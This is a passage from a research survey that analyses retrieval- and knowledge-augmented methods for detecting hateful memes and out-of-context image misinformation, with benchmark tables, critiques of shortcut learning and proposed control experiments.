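| Training | Use of HarMeme labels | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning on Hateful Memes | None | 55.2% | 63.0% |
| LMM-RGCL on Hateful Memes, answer in words | None | 60.3% | 64.5% |
| LMM-RGCL on Hateful Memes, added classifier | None | 52.2% | 57.9% |
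| Plain fine-tuning on Hateful Memes | Four examples in the prompt | 62.4% | 67.2% |
| No meme training | Vote | 72.4% | 80.1% |
| Plain fine-tuning on Hateful Memes | Vote | 75.4% | 84.5% |
| LMM-RGCL on Hateful Memes | Vote | 81.7% | 88.8% |
| Plain fine-tuning on HarMeme | Training | 85.9% | 91.8% |

Adding the vote to the plainly fine-tuned model raises its accuracy by 20.2 points, and replacing plain fine-tuning with LMM-RGCL adds another 6.3. About three quarters of the total gain therefore comes from access to HarMeme's labels. Even the original model, with no training on memes, reaches 72.4 percent accuracy with the vote.

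This also explains why RGCL transferred so badly in Saha and colleagues' comparison, where it had no labelled examples from the new datasets. LMM-RGCL also performs badly without such examples, and its added classifier labels barely half of HarMeme correctly. Contrastive training makes new labels more useful but doesn't produce a decision rule that works on other datasets.

The vote can still be a good way for an operator to use new labels. With LLaVA, it needed no retraining and slightly outperformed plain fine-tuning on HarMeme itself, which reached 79.1 percent. With Qwen2-VL-7B, it scored about four points lower than fine-tuning on HarMeme. Neither comparison shows that the vote reduces reliance on shortcuts.

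*All Changes May Have Invariant Principles* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested RA-HMD on GOAT-Bench, a benchmark that combines existing meme collections. Accuracy averaged about 72 percent when the labelled history came from the same category as the test memes, and about 52 percent when it came from the other four categories. The categories include sarcasm as well as racism and misogyny, so part of the drop comes from labels meaning different things in different categories.

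The same team also tested RA-HMD on memes from Twitter. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower when the system retrieved labelled posts from the previous quarter rather than the same quarter. However, accuracy in one quarter was only 31 percent, far worse than guessing on a two-class task, which suggests a problem with the setup.

*Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the published version of LMM-RGCL, reports that the method withstands adversarial attacks better than plain fine-tuning. An adversarial attack alters an input to provoke a wrong answer, and how far resisting one is evidence against shortcut learning depends on the alteration. Scattering black and white pixels over a meme, for instance, leaves the word "smell" readable and the correct label unchanged, so a classifier that relied on that word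 would still label the meme correctly.

### Patterns and rules from past cases

Retrieved posts come with labels but no explanation of why those labels apply. Three recent systems use a language model to write lessons based on past memes. They then retrieve the lessons that seem relevant to a new meme and add them to a vision-language model's prompt.

*Fall into a Pit, Gain in a Wit* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents PatMD, which stores "misjudgment risk patterns" from past memes. For each meme, OpenAI's GPT-4o records the general category, the subject, the rhetorical technique and how the meme carries it out. It then describes why a model might wrongly flag the meme, if it is harmless, or miss it, if it is harmful. One pattern is that neutral text can accompany images that implicitly dehumanise people.

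PatMD first searches for patterns by image and text similarity. It then adds 0.1 to a candidate's score for each of the four levels that matches, working down from the general category and stopping at the first mismatch. In one example, two memes use "vegetable" as an insult to disabled people but look quite different. They match at all four levels, which raises their similarity score from 0.55 to 0.95. PatMD adds the two highest-scoring patterns to the prompt, which instructs the model to analyze the meme independently before using them.

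On GOAT-Bench, PatMD raised the macro-F1 of InternVL3-14B from 59.4 to 70.9. When Wang and colleagues replaced the initial similarity search with a random draw, the score was 66.9. Nearly two thirds of the gain therefore didn't depend on that search, although later ranking may have picked the better patterns from the random draw. General warnings about irony and false alarms, or the structured prompt itself, may account for much of the gain. The experiment didn't include a version that received the raw labelled memes, so it can't show whether the written patterns are better than examples.

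PatMD also improved accuracy from 67.0 to 72.6 percent on 500 political memes posted between April and July 2025, without any new entries in its database. This is a fairer transfer test than LMM-RGCL's because PatMD had no labels from the new set. However, the database included older memes about US politics, so the subject wasn't new.

RepMD, Jiang and colleagues' system, retrieves design concepts, which describe how someone might construct a harmful meme. It focuses on past memes that at least three of five vision-language models misclassified. Another model answers questions about each element of a meme, including whether something else could replace it, why the designer chose it and whether the replacement would be harmful. This resembles a counterfactual test, but the answers are only verbal, and nobody checks a classifier's prediction on the altered meme. One resulting concept is using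 objects from the video game Minecraft, such as an exploding creature, in place of real weapons.

Retrieving past cases improved RepMD's accuracy on GOAT-Bench, and matching them by design worked better than matching them by appearance. With GPT-4o, RepMD reached 82.3 percent accuracy when the past cases came from the same category and 80.0 percent when they came from other categories. (The paper's accuracy and F1 columns may be swapped, but the values are close.) These scores fell to 78.2 and 77.1 percent when cases were chosen by image similarity, and to 76.3 and 70.9 percent when the model wrote the design steps itself without retrieved cases.

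RepMD's small loss across categories is less impressive than it seems next to RA-HMD's 20-point loss, because GPT-4o had no training on the old categories that could skew its predictions. On its own, it already averaged 69.4 percent.

In *MemeLogos*, Gu, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared rules directly with raw examples. They took cases from MemeMind, a dataset of memes with written reasoning, and broke each one into parts, such as the visible cue, the rhetorical device, the target and the consequence. They grouped similar cases, separated harmful from harmless ones within each group, and had a model write a general rule for each set. The resulting graph of 2,541 rules links each rule to its parts, its supporting cases and similar rules that lead to the opposite verdict.

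The system retrieves three rules for each verdict. As in PatMD, the model first interprets the meme without help. It then checks that interpretation against the rules. The opposite-verdict rules serve much the same purpose as RGCL's opposite-label neighbours, because they direct attention to what distinguishes a harmful case from a similar harmless one. The table shows the results with Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, on MemeMind's test set.

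| What the model receives | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The meme alone | 73.2% | 66.3% |
| Similar labelled memes | 83.0% | 80.4% |
| Rules as plain text | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| Rules from the graph | 87.0% | 85.2% |
| Rules from the graph, without opposite-verdict links | 85.3% | 83.5% |
| Rules from the graph, without the checking procedure | 64.6% | 39.5% |

Turning the memes into plain-text rules made no difference on its own, even though the rules drew on MemeMind's written reasoning. The four-point gain came from the graph, which lets the system look up rules by their separate parts and supply both sides of an argument. When Gu and colleagues retrieved the most relevant rules regardless of verdict, accuracy was 85.1 percent.

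The last row shows that retrieval can make a model's results worse. When the model was given conflicting rules and no procedure for weighing them, it did worse than with the meme alone. The two scores together imply that it missed roughly three quarters of the harmful memes.

A harmful rule can rest on a single meme, while a harmless rule needs at least three. The lower threshold was meant to keep rules for rare kinds of harm, but it could create new shortcuts, because a rule drawn from one meme may describe an accidental feature of that meme.

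MemeLogos also did well on PrideMM, the collection about the LGBTQ+ movement, using only rules from MemeMind. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 64.7 to 77.5 percent, close to the 78.1 percent that RA-HMD achieved after training on PrideMM. The gain can't come from new labels, but it could come partly from the two-step prompt, because the comparison with raw examples and plain-text rules covered only MemeMind. A counterfactual test would be needed to tell whether the rules make the model use the relation between image and text or just flag more of the right topics.

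### TikTok's production system

*Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (Liang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a retrieval system that TikTok runs alongside its classifiers to handle harmful trends that appear faster than the company can collect training data. When a trend emerges, moderators or a clustering program choose "seed" videos that represent it. The system compares the embedding of each new upload with those of the seeds, and uploads that are similar enough are reviewed, restricted or escalated. Staff can replace seeds or change the thresholds as results come in.

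The embedding model was trained on 430 million videos, 230 million of them with detailed risk labels. Its contrastive loss pulls together videos with the same kind of risk and pushes apart those with different labels, even if they look alike. The method resembles RGCL on a much larger scale.

In an offline test on 25 trends, the system used 5 percent of each trend's videos as seeds and reached an AUC of 0.996, compared with 0.853 for a classifier that had never seen the trends. In production, adding retrieval increased the number of moderation actions by 10.3 percent. Liang and colleagues checked three trends by hand, each with 120 to 225 videos, and found that retrieval caught 96 to 100 percent of the videos, while the classifier caught about 1 to 2 percent. TikTok could respond to a trend within a day instead of about five days, and the cost of handling a trend fell by more than 80 percent.

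These practical gains are large, but they arose because the retrieval system had examples of the trend and the classifier didn't. The same kind of advantage explains most of LMM-RGCL's transfer gain. More actions also don't necessarily mean better decisions. Liang and colleagues say that other key metrics didn't change significantly, but for the three trends they report only the share of videos found, not the share of matches that were wrong.

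Operators often want surface similarity here, since a trend may consist of near-copies of one clip. But it could also wrongly flag a video that reuses the clip to condemn it. In the offline test, a video's score was its highest similarity to any seed, so harmless examples could not outvote harmful ones, whereas in RGCL they can.

### When neighbours correct a shortcut and when they repeat it

In the voting example, three labelled compliments corrected the classification of the rose meme because the embedding placed the compliments closer to the rose meme than the insults were. If the embedding reflects only the text, the skunk meme and the rose meme have the same embedding and the same neighbours, because they have the same caption. The three compliments still lower the rose meme's score to 0.26, but they also lower the skunk meme's score to 0.26, so the vote now misses the insult. No set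 of labels can correct both classifications, because posts with the same embedding get the same score.

Results on Hateful Memes fit this account. Mei and colleagues classified its memes by a vote among labelled examples from the same dataset, using embeddings from models trained only on HarMeme. The vote was right 50.3 percent of the time with HateCLIPper's embeddings, no better than guessing, and 59.9 percent of the time with RGCL's.

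The larger Qwen2-VL-7B, also trained on HarMeme with LMM-RGCL, reached 69.3 percent with the vote and 64.3 percent without it. This 5-point gain is much smaller than the 21-point gain on HarMeme, even though Hateful Memes supplied nearly three times as many labelled examples. The gain is probably smaller because many memes in Hateful Memes have a near-copy with the opposite label, so the closest neighbour often has the wrong label.

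The large gain on HarMeme may be partly because surface similarity predicts the label well there. Most of HarMeme's memes showing Donald Trump are very harmful, so a harmless meme showing him may retrieve mostly harmful neighbours, whose vote would label it harmful. Retrieval would then be raising accuracy on HarMeme by replacing a shortcut from the old dataset with one from the new dataset.

Retrieved neighbours can correct a shortcut if the database contains exceptions to it and the embedding places each exception near the posts it should correct. Researchers can easily check both conditions by retrieving neighbours for each member of an image counterfactual pair and comparing the two lists. If the lists are nearly identical, the system is matching on the caption. If they differ but the vote is still wrong, the database probably lacks the right examples, and labelling more posts should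 help.

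## Retrieving background knowledge about people, symbols and events

Some systems look up facts about the people, symbols and events in a post and give them to the classifier. These facts can identify the person in a picture or explain a symbol, whereas a labelled neighbour only shows how people judged a similar post. Looking up facts is the most direct remedy for missing knowledge, and it raises scores on most of the datasets researchers have tried, but their experiments don't establish whether the facts themselves cause the gain.

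### From a face to a fact

A meme that puts the caption "hide and seek champion" over a photograph of Anne Frank mocks a victim of the Holocaust. A classifier can detect the mockery only if it has the fact that she hid from the Nazis for two years before her arrest. A retrieval system needs several steps to supply this fact, and each can fail.

| Step | What should happen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
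| Recognise | An image-search program returns the name "Anne Frank" | It returns nothing, or the name of an actress who played her |
| Query | The system searches an encyclopedia for her name | The search returns a film or a museum, or the children's game if the query came from the caption |
| Select | The system picks the passage about her years in hiding | It picks an opening line that describes her only as a diarist |
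| Attach | The passage joins the caption and the picture as input | The text encoder cuts off the end of a long passage, or the model can't link the passage to the face |
| Classify | The classifier connects the hiding with the joke | It ignores the passage, or treats any mention of the Nazis as a sign of hate |

The last error creates a new shortcut. Suppose someone posts the same photograph as a tribute, with the caption "born on this day in 1929", so that the joke and the tribute form a text counterfactual. The system recognises the same face and retrieves the same passage, so a classifier that flags mentions of the Nazis would flag the tribute too.

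An image counterfactual wouldn't expose the problem. Putting the joke's caption over a picture of a toddler behind a curtain removes the passage about the Nazis along with the face, so the same faulty classifier labels both memes correctly. Text counterfactuals are therefore the stricter test when a system retrieves facts from the picture, and image counterfactuals are stricter when it retrieves them from the caption.

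*MemeGraphs* (Kougia, Fetzel et al., 2023) uses a simple version of this pipeline. One program finds names in a meme's caption and retrieves a one-line description of each from Wikidata, a free database of facts. An example is "American politician, businessman, and 29th Governor of New Mexico". Another program lists the objects in the picture and how they relate, for example "man wearing shirt". Both outputs are added to the caption, and the combined text is passed to BERT. The system would fail on the Anne Frank meme at the first step because the caption contains no name.

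Kougia and colleagues trained and tested the system on MultiOFF, a set of 743 memes from the 2016 US presidential election, and found that the added text can improve BERT's predictions. They also had two people correct the object lists and add background knowledge by hand, but the models did better with the automatic version. If accurate facts were responsible for the gain, the corrections should have helped. The automatic method linked more entities than the people did, so the amount of added text may have mattered more than its accuracy. The test set has only 149 memes, so any small difference is uncertain.

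### Race and gender labels

The system that won the 2020 Hateful Memes competition used names without background facts. *Enhance Multimodal Transformer With External Label And In-Domain Pretrain* (Zhu, 2020) describes the system, which combined four early-fusion models and reached an AUC of 84.5 percent, four points above the fourth-placed entry. A Google image service supplied names for what each picture showed. Zhu preferred it to a fixed source such as Wikipedia because new memes appear every few days or weeks, but conceded that a name without background solves only half the problem. For the Anne Frank meme, the classifier would receive her name, but any facts about her would have to come from the classifier itself.

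Zhu also ran FairFace, a program that guesses the race and gender of each face. Almost half of the dataset's hateful memes involve race or ethnicity, and Zhu argued that a model can't learn to recognise race from a few thousand examples. The system turned each name or guess into text linked to the relevant region of the picture.

The labels clearly improved VL-BERT and ERNIE-ViL. UNITER and Oscar, which are designed similarly to VL-BERT, did no better with them, or did slightly worse. Zhu suggests that these two models lack a built-in way to tie a piece of text to an image region, or represent text less well. Zhu didn't test the names separately from the race and gender guesses, so it is unclear which helped.

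MemeFier also used FairFace to analyze faces. Koutlis and colleagues gained 1.4 points of AUC from FairFace's predictions, which is small for a validation set of 500 memes, where a single AUC has a standard error of about 2 points. The difference between the two scores is somewhat more precise because both come from the same memes. Zhu got a similar gain, from 76.5 to 77.8 percent, without any outside information. UNITER had been pretrained to predict whether a text matches an image, and Zhu reused that part of the network, with "match" as the starting point for "harmless" and "mismatch" for "hateful".

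Race and gender labels could easily become an identity shortcut. Suppose 60 percent of the training memes showing a face of one race are hateful, compared with 30 percent of the other memes. The odds that a meme is hateful are then 1.5 in the first group and 0.43 in the second, so a classifier can learn to multiply the odds by 3.5 whenever it receives that label. For a birthday greeting, this would raise the predicted probability of hate from 35 to 65 percent because of the race of the person in the photograph.

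The labels also have a legitimate use, since a gender label can help a classifier learn that "dishwasher" may be an insult over a picture of a woman but not over a picture of an appliance. Leaving the label out may not remove the shortcut, because an image encoder may still pick up race and gender from the picture.

Even in the dishwasher example, the classifier could misuse the label. FairFace returns no label for a picture without a face. If annotators often made hateful memes harmless by replacing a person with an object, the presence of any label would help the classifier separate the hateful and harmless versions, whatever the race or gender.

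Swapping in faces of another race or gender under harmless captions, or comparing false alarms across groups, would help to tell these uses apart. Neither Zhu nor Koutlis and colleagues reported such tests. They also didn't report scores on counterfactual pairs or on a dataset the model hadn't trained on, and they didn't try randomly shuffled labels as a control, so their results don't answer the objection.

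### Background attached to each entity

*KID* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the classifier background knowledge about entities as well as their names. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, describes each meme and inserts a short explanation in brackets after each important entity. After "Pepe the Frog", for example, it might add that far-right groups often use this character. Qwen2.5-VL-7B then receives the meme and the description. It learns to produce both the label in words and a score from a small added classifier, and the score determines the final classification.

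Gemini also generates the descriptions for new memes at test time. It does this without retrieving any sources, so the background knowledge comes from its weights. This knowledge is external to Qwen, but nobody checks it, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may be incomplete or wrong for niche or very recent references.

The table shows accuracy on Hateful Memes, on MAMI (misogyny) and on BanglaAbuseMeme, a set of Bengali memes labelled as abusive or not.

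| System | Hateful Memes | MAMI | BanglaAbuseMeme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone, with examples in the prompt | 85.3% | 78.4% | 85.4% |
| Qwen, plain fine-tuning | 78.6% | 72.4% | 70.4% |
| Qwen, two outputs | 83.9% | 82.0% | 75.1% |
| Qwen, two outputs and description without background | 83.4% | 79.7% | 76.1% |
| KID (two outputs and description with background) | 85.4% | 89.3% | 90.3% |

On Hateful Memes, most of KID's advantage over plain fine-tuning comes from the second output. Adding the background to the description gains 2 points, and the final accuracy is almost the same as Gemini's. Qwen may simply be copying Gemini's classification of each meme there. Copying can't fully explain the other two results, because KID scores 11 points higher than Gemini on MAMI and 5 points higher on BanglaAbuseMeme.

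The Bengali result is the most likely to reflect a real effect of missing knowledge. One meme mocks "Ghotis", a colloquial term for people from West Bengal, for still using missed calls to save money even though the telecom company Jio offers free calls. The background explains the term and the stereotype of stinginess behind the joke. Li and colleagues think models lack such facts because their training data contains little Bengali.

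The background for another meme is closer to a judgement of the meme than to an encyclopedia entry. The meme shows smiling women in a kitchen with the words "natural habitat", and Gemini's note describes the phrase as "a dehumanizing metaphor" that activates a stereotype. The note resembles the rules that Gu and colleagues retrieve, except that Gemini wrote it for this particular meme. A classifier can score well by learning that words such as "dehumanizing" and "stereotype" go with the label "misogynous", without using the picture or the caption. Such a classifier would repeat Gemini's mistake if Gemini misread a harmless joke about cooking.

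According to KID's formulas, Gemini receives only the image and the text, in training and at test time. It therefore produces the verdicts in its notes without being given the correct labels, although the abstract calls the method "label-constrained".

Li and colleagues also varied the number of background items per meme. The table shows AUC for the first two datasets and F1 for the others, which include ToxiCN_MM, a set of Chinese memes.

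| Items | Hateful Memes | MAMI | ToxiCN_MM | BanglaAbuseMeme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.8 | 91.2 | 82.6 | 71.1 |
| 1 | 92.6 | 95.8 | 84.5 | 89.6 |
| 2 | 93.2 | 96.4 | 83.5 | 89.9 |
| 3 | 92.4 | 97.2 | 82.6 | 88.9 |
| 4 | 91.7 | 96.8 | 82.8 | 88.4 |
| 5 | 90.9 | 96.4 | 84.1 | 88.4 |

The first item brings most of the gain. Using two items gave the best result on five of the eight tasks in the full experiment, which also covers finer categories such as the type of misogyny. On Hateful Memes, using five items was no better than using none, and Li and colleagues attribute such declines to irrelevant material. KID's main scores use the best number of items for each dataset, so they are slightly too high if the researchers chose that number using test results.

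The position of the background also matters. When Li and colleagues moved the same items from the middle of the description to a list at the end, macro-F1 fell by 2.7 to 3.6 points on the four tasks they tried. On two of these tasks, the list gave little or no improvement over using no background. Macro-F1 was 78.9 with the list and 78.8 without background for types of harm in Chinese memes, and 73.3 and 74.0 for the targets of Bengali memes. A correct fact can therefore fail to help if the model doesn't connect it to the right part of the meme.

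One of the errors that KID corrects is a similar failure to use available knowledge. A COVID-19 meme shows a bottle of Corona beer, and its correct target is an organisation, the brewer. When prompted directly, Gemini answered "society", even though it could also generate the note identifying the beer and its maker.

Li and colleagues trained KID separately on each dataset. They reported no results for counterfactual pairs, datasets not used in its training, or irrelevant background. The description without background is a partial control because it shows that extra text alone doesn't produce the gain.

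### Facts that shape the training but not the input

ProKDA, the system in *Learn Before You Judge*, draws background knowledge from Wikipedia. For each training meme, GPT-4o writes one or two short search queries, then uses the retrieved text to explain what the caption and picture each convey and how they work together. A reference to the Holocaust, for instance, leads to a passage on the event and its antisemitic context.

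Qwen2.5-VL then trains in three stages. In the first, it learns to produce these explanations together with the meme's label and the group under attack. In the second, it learns to answer only yes or no. The third returns to the training memes on which the model had low confidence, meaning its more likely answer had a probability below 60 percent (80 percent for a smaller version). This stage uses direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred answer, here the correct label, more likely relative to a rejected one, here the opposite label.

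GPT-4o receives the correct label and the attacked group when it writes the queries and the explanations. This doesn't leak the labels into the test, because at test time Qwen receives only the meme and the question of whether it is hateful, with no retrieved text.

The label does affect the training text. GPT-4o could search for the Holocaust when given the joke about Anne Frank with the label "hateful", and for her diary when given the tribute with the same photograph and the label "harmless". The facts it retrieves would then depend on the label, and Qwen could learn to associate the Holocaust with hate instead of learning how the caption changes the meaning. The instructions make this more likely because they call for background that helps explain the meme's "hateful implication", even when the meme is harmless.

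The design also prevents ProKDA from looking anything up when it classifies a new post. If a symbol acquires a hateful meaning after training, developers have to build new training text and retrain the model.

ProKDA raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Hateful Memes from 75.6 percent with plain fine-tuning to 83.5 percent. It also raised accuracy from 78.9 to 83.1 percent on MAMI and from 77.7 to 80.3 percent on PrideMM. The next table gives accuracy on Hateful Memes with different combinations of stages.

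| Training stages | 3-billion model | 7-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1% | 63.4% |
| Background only | 68.5% | 74.7% |
| Yes-or-no answers only | 72.2% | 75.6% |
| Background, then yes-or-no answers | 76.5% | 81.9% |
| Yes-or-no answers, then unsure cases | 76.2% | 80.4% |
| All three | 80.2% | 83.5% |

For the larger model, the background stage adds 6.3 points without the third stage and 3.1 points with it. The third stage doesn't require background, and adding only this stage to yes-or-no training gains 4.8 points, compared with 7.9 for the full method.

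Even those 3.1 points may not come from Wikipedia. The background stage also gives the model GPT-4o's interpretation of each meme, the name of the attacked group and another round of training on the labels. No version of the experiment removed only the Wikipedia text. In the closest comparison, judges chose between ProKDA's explanations of 100 hateful memes and ones that GPT-4o wrote from the meme and its label, without Wikipedia. Language-model judges preferred ProKDA's more than 80 percent of the time, and human judges also favoured them. The Wikipedia text may therefore make the explanations better, but so may the fixed questions that GPT-4o answers. Nobody trained a classifier on the alternative explanations to see whether accuracy would drop.

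The same background text can also lower accuracy. When the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model in a single stage to write the explanation before the label, its accuracy on Hateful Memes was 72.0 percent, lower than with plain fine-tuning.

ProKDA still misses some memes that an encyclopedia would do little to explain. One shows two people with intellectual disabilities making "vegetable soup", where "vegetable" is an insult. The model treated the image as an ordinary kitchen scene and failed to recognise whom the meme was about. Searching for "vegetable soup" would not have provided that information.

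ProKDA was trained and tested separately on each dataset, so all its tests were in-domain. Hateful Memes contains counterfactuals, but the paper reports only overall scores, not how often the model classified both a meme and its counterfactual correctly. The paper also has no experiment with irrelevant background knowledge.

### When generated text repeats the post

Sometimes the added knowledge mostly restates the meme. Tzelepi and Mezaris (2025), in *Improving Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Exploiting LMM-Generated Knowledge*, asked MiniGPT-4, an open vision-language model, for ten descriptions of each meme and ten emotions it might provoke. They turned these into embeddings and added them to the embeddings of the image and its text. A small network then classified the result. They tried two encoders, CLIP, which cuts off text after 77 tokens, and LongCLIP, which accepts 248. The table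 gives accuracy averaged over five runs.

| Input | Harm-C, CLIP | Harm-C, LongCLIP | PrideMM, CLIP | PrideMM, LongCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and text | 84.63% | 85.59% | 75.21% | 76.06% |
| With descriptions | 85.25% | 86.05% | 75.51% | 75.38% |
| With descriptions and emotions | 85.65% | 86.21% | 75.89% | 75.47% |

The descriptions raised accuracy in three of the four settings and lowered it on PrideMM with LongCLIP. All four changes are small. The 0.62-point gain on Harm-C with CLIP is about two of the 354 test memes, and the 0.68-point loss on PrideMM is about three of the 472 test memes.

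Tzelepi and Mezaris attribute the loss to the length of the captions. In PrideMM, 489 memes have text longer than 77 tokens, compared with 64 in Harm-C. CLIP never receives the end of these texts, and a generated description can restore some of what is missing. LongCLIP reads nearly all of the text, so the description becomes redundant. Consistent with this explanation, LongCLIP without any generated text reaches 76.06 percent on PrideMM, slightly more than CLIP with both descriptions and emotions. At least part of the apparent benefit of "knowledge" on PrideMM therefore came from access to the meme's own words.

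MiniGPT-4 also performed poorly at classifying harm, getting 1,089 of the 3,013 Harm-C training memes wrong when Tzelepi and Mezaris prompted it to say whether they were harmful. They used these errors to identify difficult memes, which they then emphasized in training. On PrideMM with LongCLIP, this training produced the best result, 76.48 percent, without any descriptions or emotions. The study trains on its two datasets separately and includes no counterfactual pairs or irrelevant descriptions.

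Better-written explanations don't necessarily help much either. In *Is Having Rationales Enough?* (2025), Lu, Xu and colleagues questioned whether giving a detector machine-written rationales is enough. *Learn Before You Judge* describes their system, M2KE, as using several agents to produce high-quality rationales, which a separate detector uses as added knowledge. M2KE reaches 75.8 percent accuracy on Hateful Memes. ExplainHM, an earlier system whose rationales come from a debate between models, reaches 75.6 percent with the same underlying model. The scores come from different papers, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little sign that higher-quality rationales improve detection.

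### Replacing the facts with irrelevant ones

A simple control can show whether relevant facts cause a gain. Researchers keep the system and its training the same, but replace each retrieved fact with a random one of similar length. The gain then splits into two parts:

total gain = (random facts − no facts) + (matched facts − random facts)

The first part comes from having any extra input at all, and only the second depends on whether the facts are relevant.

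Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, ran this control on five language models that receive facts from databases. The tasks used only text. When the task was finding medical terms in documents, BERT scored an F1 of 92.5 without added facts. K-BERT, a version that inserts facts into the sentence, scored 94.0 with matched facts and 93.9 with random ones, so 1.4 points of the 1.5-point gain did not depend on the facts being relevant. Replacing the facts with random numbers gave 93.8.

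Fu and colleagues found much the same across 12 datasets. They suggest that the added facts act as noise, which can help during training in the way that slightly altered copies of the data do. When they supplied facts from a smaller, cleaned-up collection, matched facts worked better than random ones. The models they tested are older and smaller than Qwen2.5-VL, which can read an explanation written in ordinary sentences, so the result may not carry over to memes. It still shows that comparing models with and without added knowledge is not enough.

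Researchers could test whether the content of KID's background knowledge matters by giving each meme the background that Gemini wrote for a different meme, both in training and at test time. Accuracy on Hateful Memes that stayed near 85.4 percent would show that the content is irrelevant, while a fall to about 83.4 percent, which KID reaches with plain descriptions, would show that it matters.

That test still wouldn't separate the effect of the facts from the effect of the verdicts, because random background has the wrong verdict about half the time. A second test could use the normally trained KID but exchange background only between test memes with the same label. A hateful meme about Anne Frank might then receive a note about women and kitchens that describes the scene as dehumanising, so the verdict would still fit the meme even though the facts wouldn't. If accuracy barely changed,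 the classifier would be relying on verdicts, or on topics associated with hate, rather than on how the facts relate to the caption and the picture.

Researchers could also change a single fact in the retrieved passage to test whether a classifier uses it. For a meme that captions a photograph of Anne Frank "hide and seek champion", the altered passage could identify her as the winner of a children's games contest, which would make the caption a sincere compliment. A classifier that uses the passage should then stop flagging the meme, unless it recognises Anne Frank without the passage.

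## Checking an image and its caption against web evidence

Background facts can identify the people in a picture, but they can't show where or when it was taken. An out-of-context image is a real photograph shared with a caption that misrepresents it. The survey *Multimodal Automated Fact-Checking* (2023) ranks this among the most common and easiest ways to create misinformation with images.

Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2023), in *VERITE*, give the example of a photograph of festival grounds covered in rubbish, which was taken in 2015 but captioned as June 2022, after a speech by the climate activist Greta Thunberg. Nothing in the picture rules out either year, so a classifier that receives only the post cannot determine whether the caption's date is correct.

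For *XFacta*, Xiao, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 2,400 posts from X, dated January 2024 to April 2025. Half came from large news organisations, and journalists or X's Community Notes had flagged the other half as false. GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023, judged 240 of these posts without outside evidence. It recognised 90.8 percent of the fake posts but only 50.8 percent of the real ones, so it could partly tell them apart but often called a post fake when it couldn't verify it.

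### Benchmarks that half a post can solve

Labelled real examples are scarce, so researchers often generate false image-caption pairs automatically. NewsCLIPpings, the most widely used collection, starts with captioned photographs from USA Today, The Washington Post, the BBC and The Guardian. To make a false pair, a program replaces the picture or the caption with a similar one from another story. The picture and caption are each still genuine, so the swap can't be detected from either one alone. In tests by Papadopoulos and colleagues on one version of the dataset, a text-only classifier scored 50.0 percent, an image-only classifier scored 53.7 percent, and a classifier given both inputs scored 84.3 percent.

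Other programs keep the picture and change a name, place or date in the caption, which can leave traces in the wording. On one such dataset, a text-only classifier reached 82.6 percent, not far below the 91.2 percent reached by one that also used the picture.

Benchmarks made from real posts can have the same weakness. The table shows the accuracy of the researchers' classifiers on two older benchmarks and on VERITE, which they built to avoid the problem.

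| Benchmark | Image only | Text only | Image and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMU-Twitter (two classes) | 83.7% | 74.7% | 80.5% |
| COSMOS (two classes) | 64.4% | 72.6% | 66.9% |
| VERITE (three classes) | 34.8% | 43.7% | 52.1% |

VMU-Twitter contains many doctored pictures, which a classifier can detect without the text. It also has only 410 training images for about 17,000 tweets, so the same picture appears with many captions. When Papadopoulos and colleagues gave their multimodal classifier one picture with three different captions, it labeled all three pairs "true".

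In COSMOS, the image is often unnecessary for judging the caption. For example, one false claim about dead people voting comes with a loosely related photograph, and a good text classifier can detect the false claim from the text alone. The researchers counted 41 percent of a sample of 200 COSMOS pairs as this kind.

VERITE contains 1,000 image-caption pairs based on 338 articles from the fact-checkers Snopes and Reuters. One article concerns a photograph of a collapsed railway bridge. The false caption places it in the Russia–Ukraine war in 2022, but the bridge collapsed near Murmansk in June 2020. VERITE pairs the photograph with its true caption and, as an example of a miscaptioned image, with the false one. It also pairs the true caption with a photograph of a collapsed bridge in Chile. VERITE uses the term "out-of-context" only for pairs like this last one, where the caption is true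 of a different picture. This report calls them "mismatched" because miscaptioned images are out of context too.

Papadopoulos and colleagues call this design modality balancing. It includes both kinds of counterfactual in the test. The two captions for the Murmansk photograph form a text counterfactual, and the two pictures for the true caption form an image counterfactual. The researchers also removed words such as "supposedly" and gave false captions the same sentence structure as true ones.

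Balancing limits rules that use only the image or only the caption, but they can still do better than guessing. A text-only rule can't separate the 338 true pairs from the 324 mismatched ones, since they share captions, but the 338 false captions appear only in miscaptioned pairs. A rule that identified every false caption from its wording could therefore get 676 of the 1,000 pairs right by labeling all the others true. The actual text-only classifier got 43.7 percent, about ten points better than guessing, so some cues in the wording remain.

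The researchers also tried to create harder training data. Their method, CHASMA, takes a news photograph and searches a large collection of misleading Reddit captions for the one most similar to the picture or to its true caption. The resulting pairs contain human irony and exaggeration, which automatic name swaps lack. Adding them to the training data raised accuracy on VERITE from 47.7 to 52.1 percent, a gain of 4.4 percentage points, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 9.2 percent.

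This gain probably did not come from better checking of captions against pictures. CHASMA produces miscaptioned images, yet accuracy on VERITE's miscaptioned images fell from 35.2 to 33.4 percent, while accuracy on true and mismatched pairs rose. The text-only classifier gained 10.6 points from the same additions, more than twice as much as the classifier with both inputs. In CHASMA, the true captions come from news outlets and the false ones from Reddit, so a classifier can learn to recognise the source's style. A classifier using only text reached 90.1 percent accuracy on CHASMA's own test pairs.

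### How readily detectors learn a writing style

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, studied such stylistic shortcuts in text-only misinformation. They used 14 existing benchmarks and two new ones made by turning questions and answers into true or false statements. They tested seven detectors: two prompted language models, two classifiers built on BERT and DeBERTa, and three classifiers designed to resist bias.

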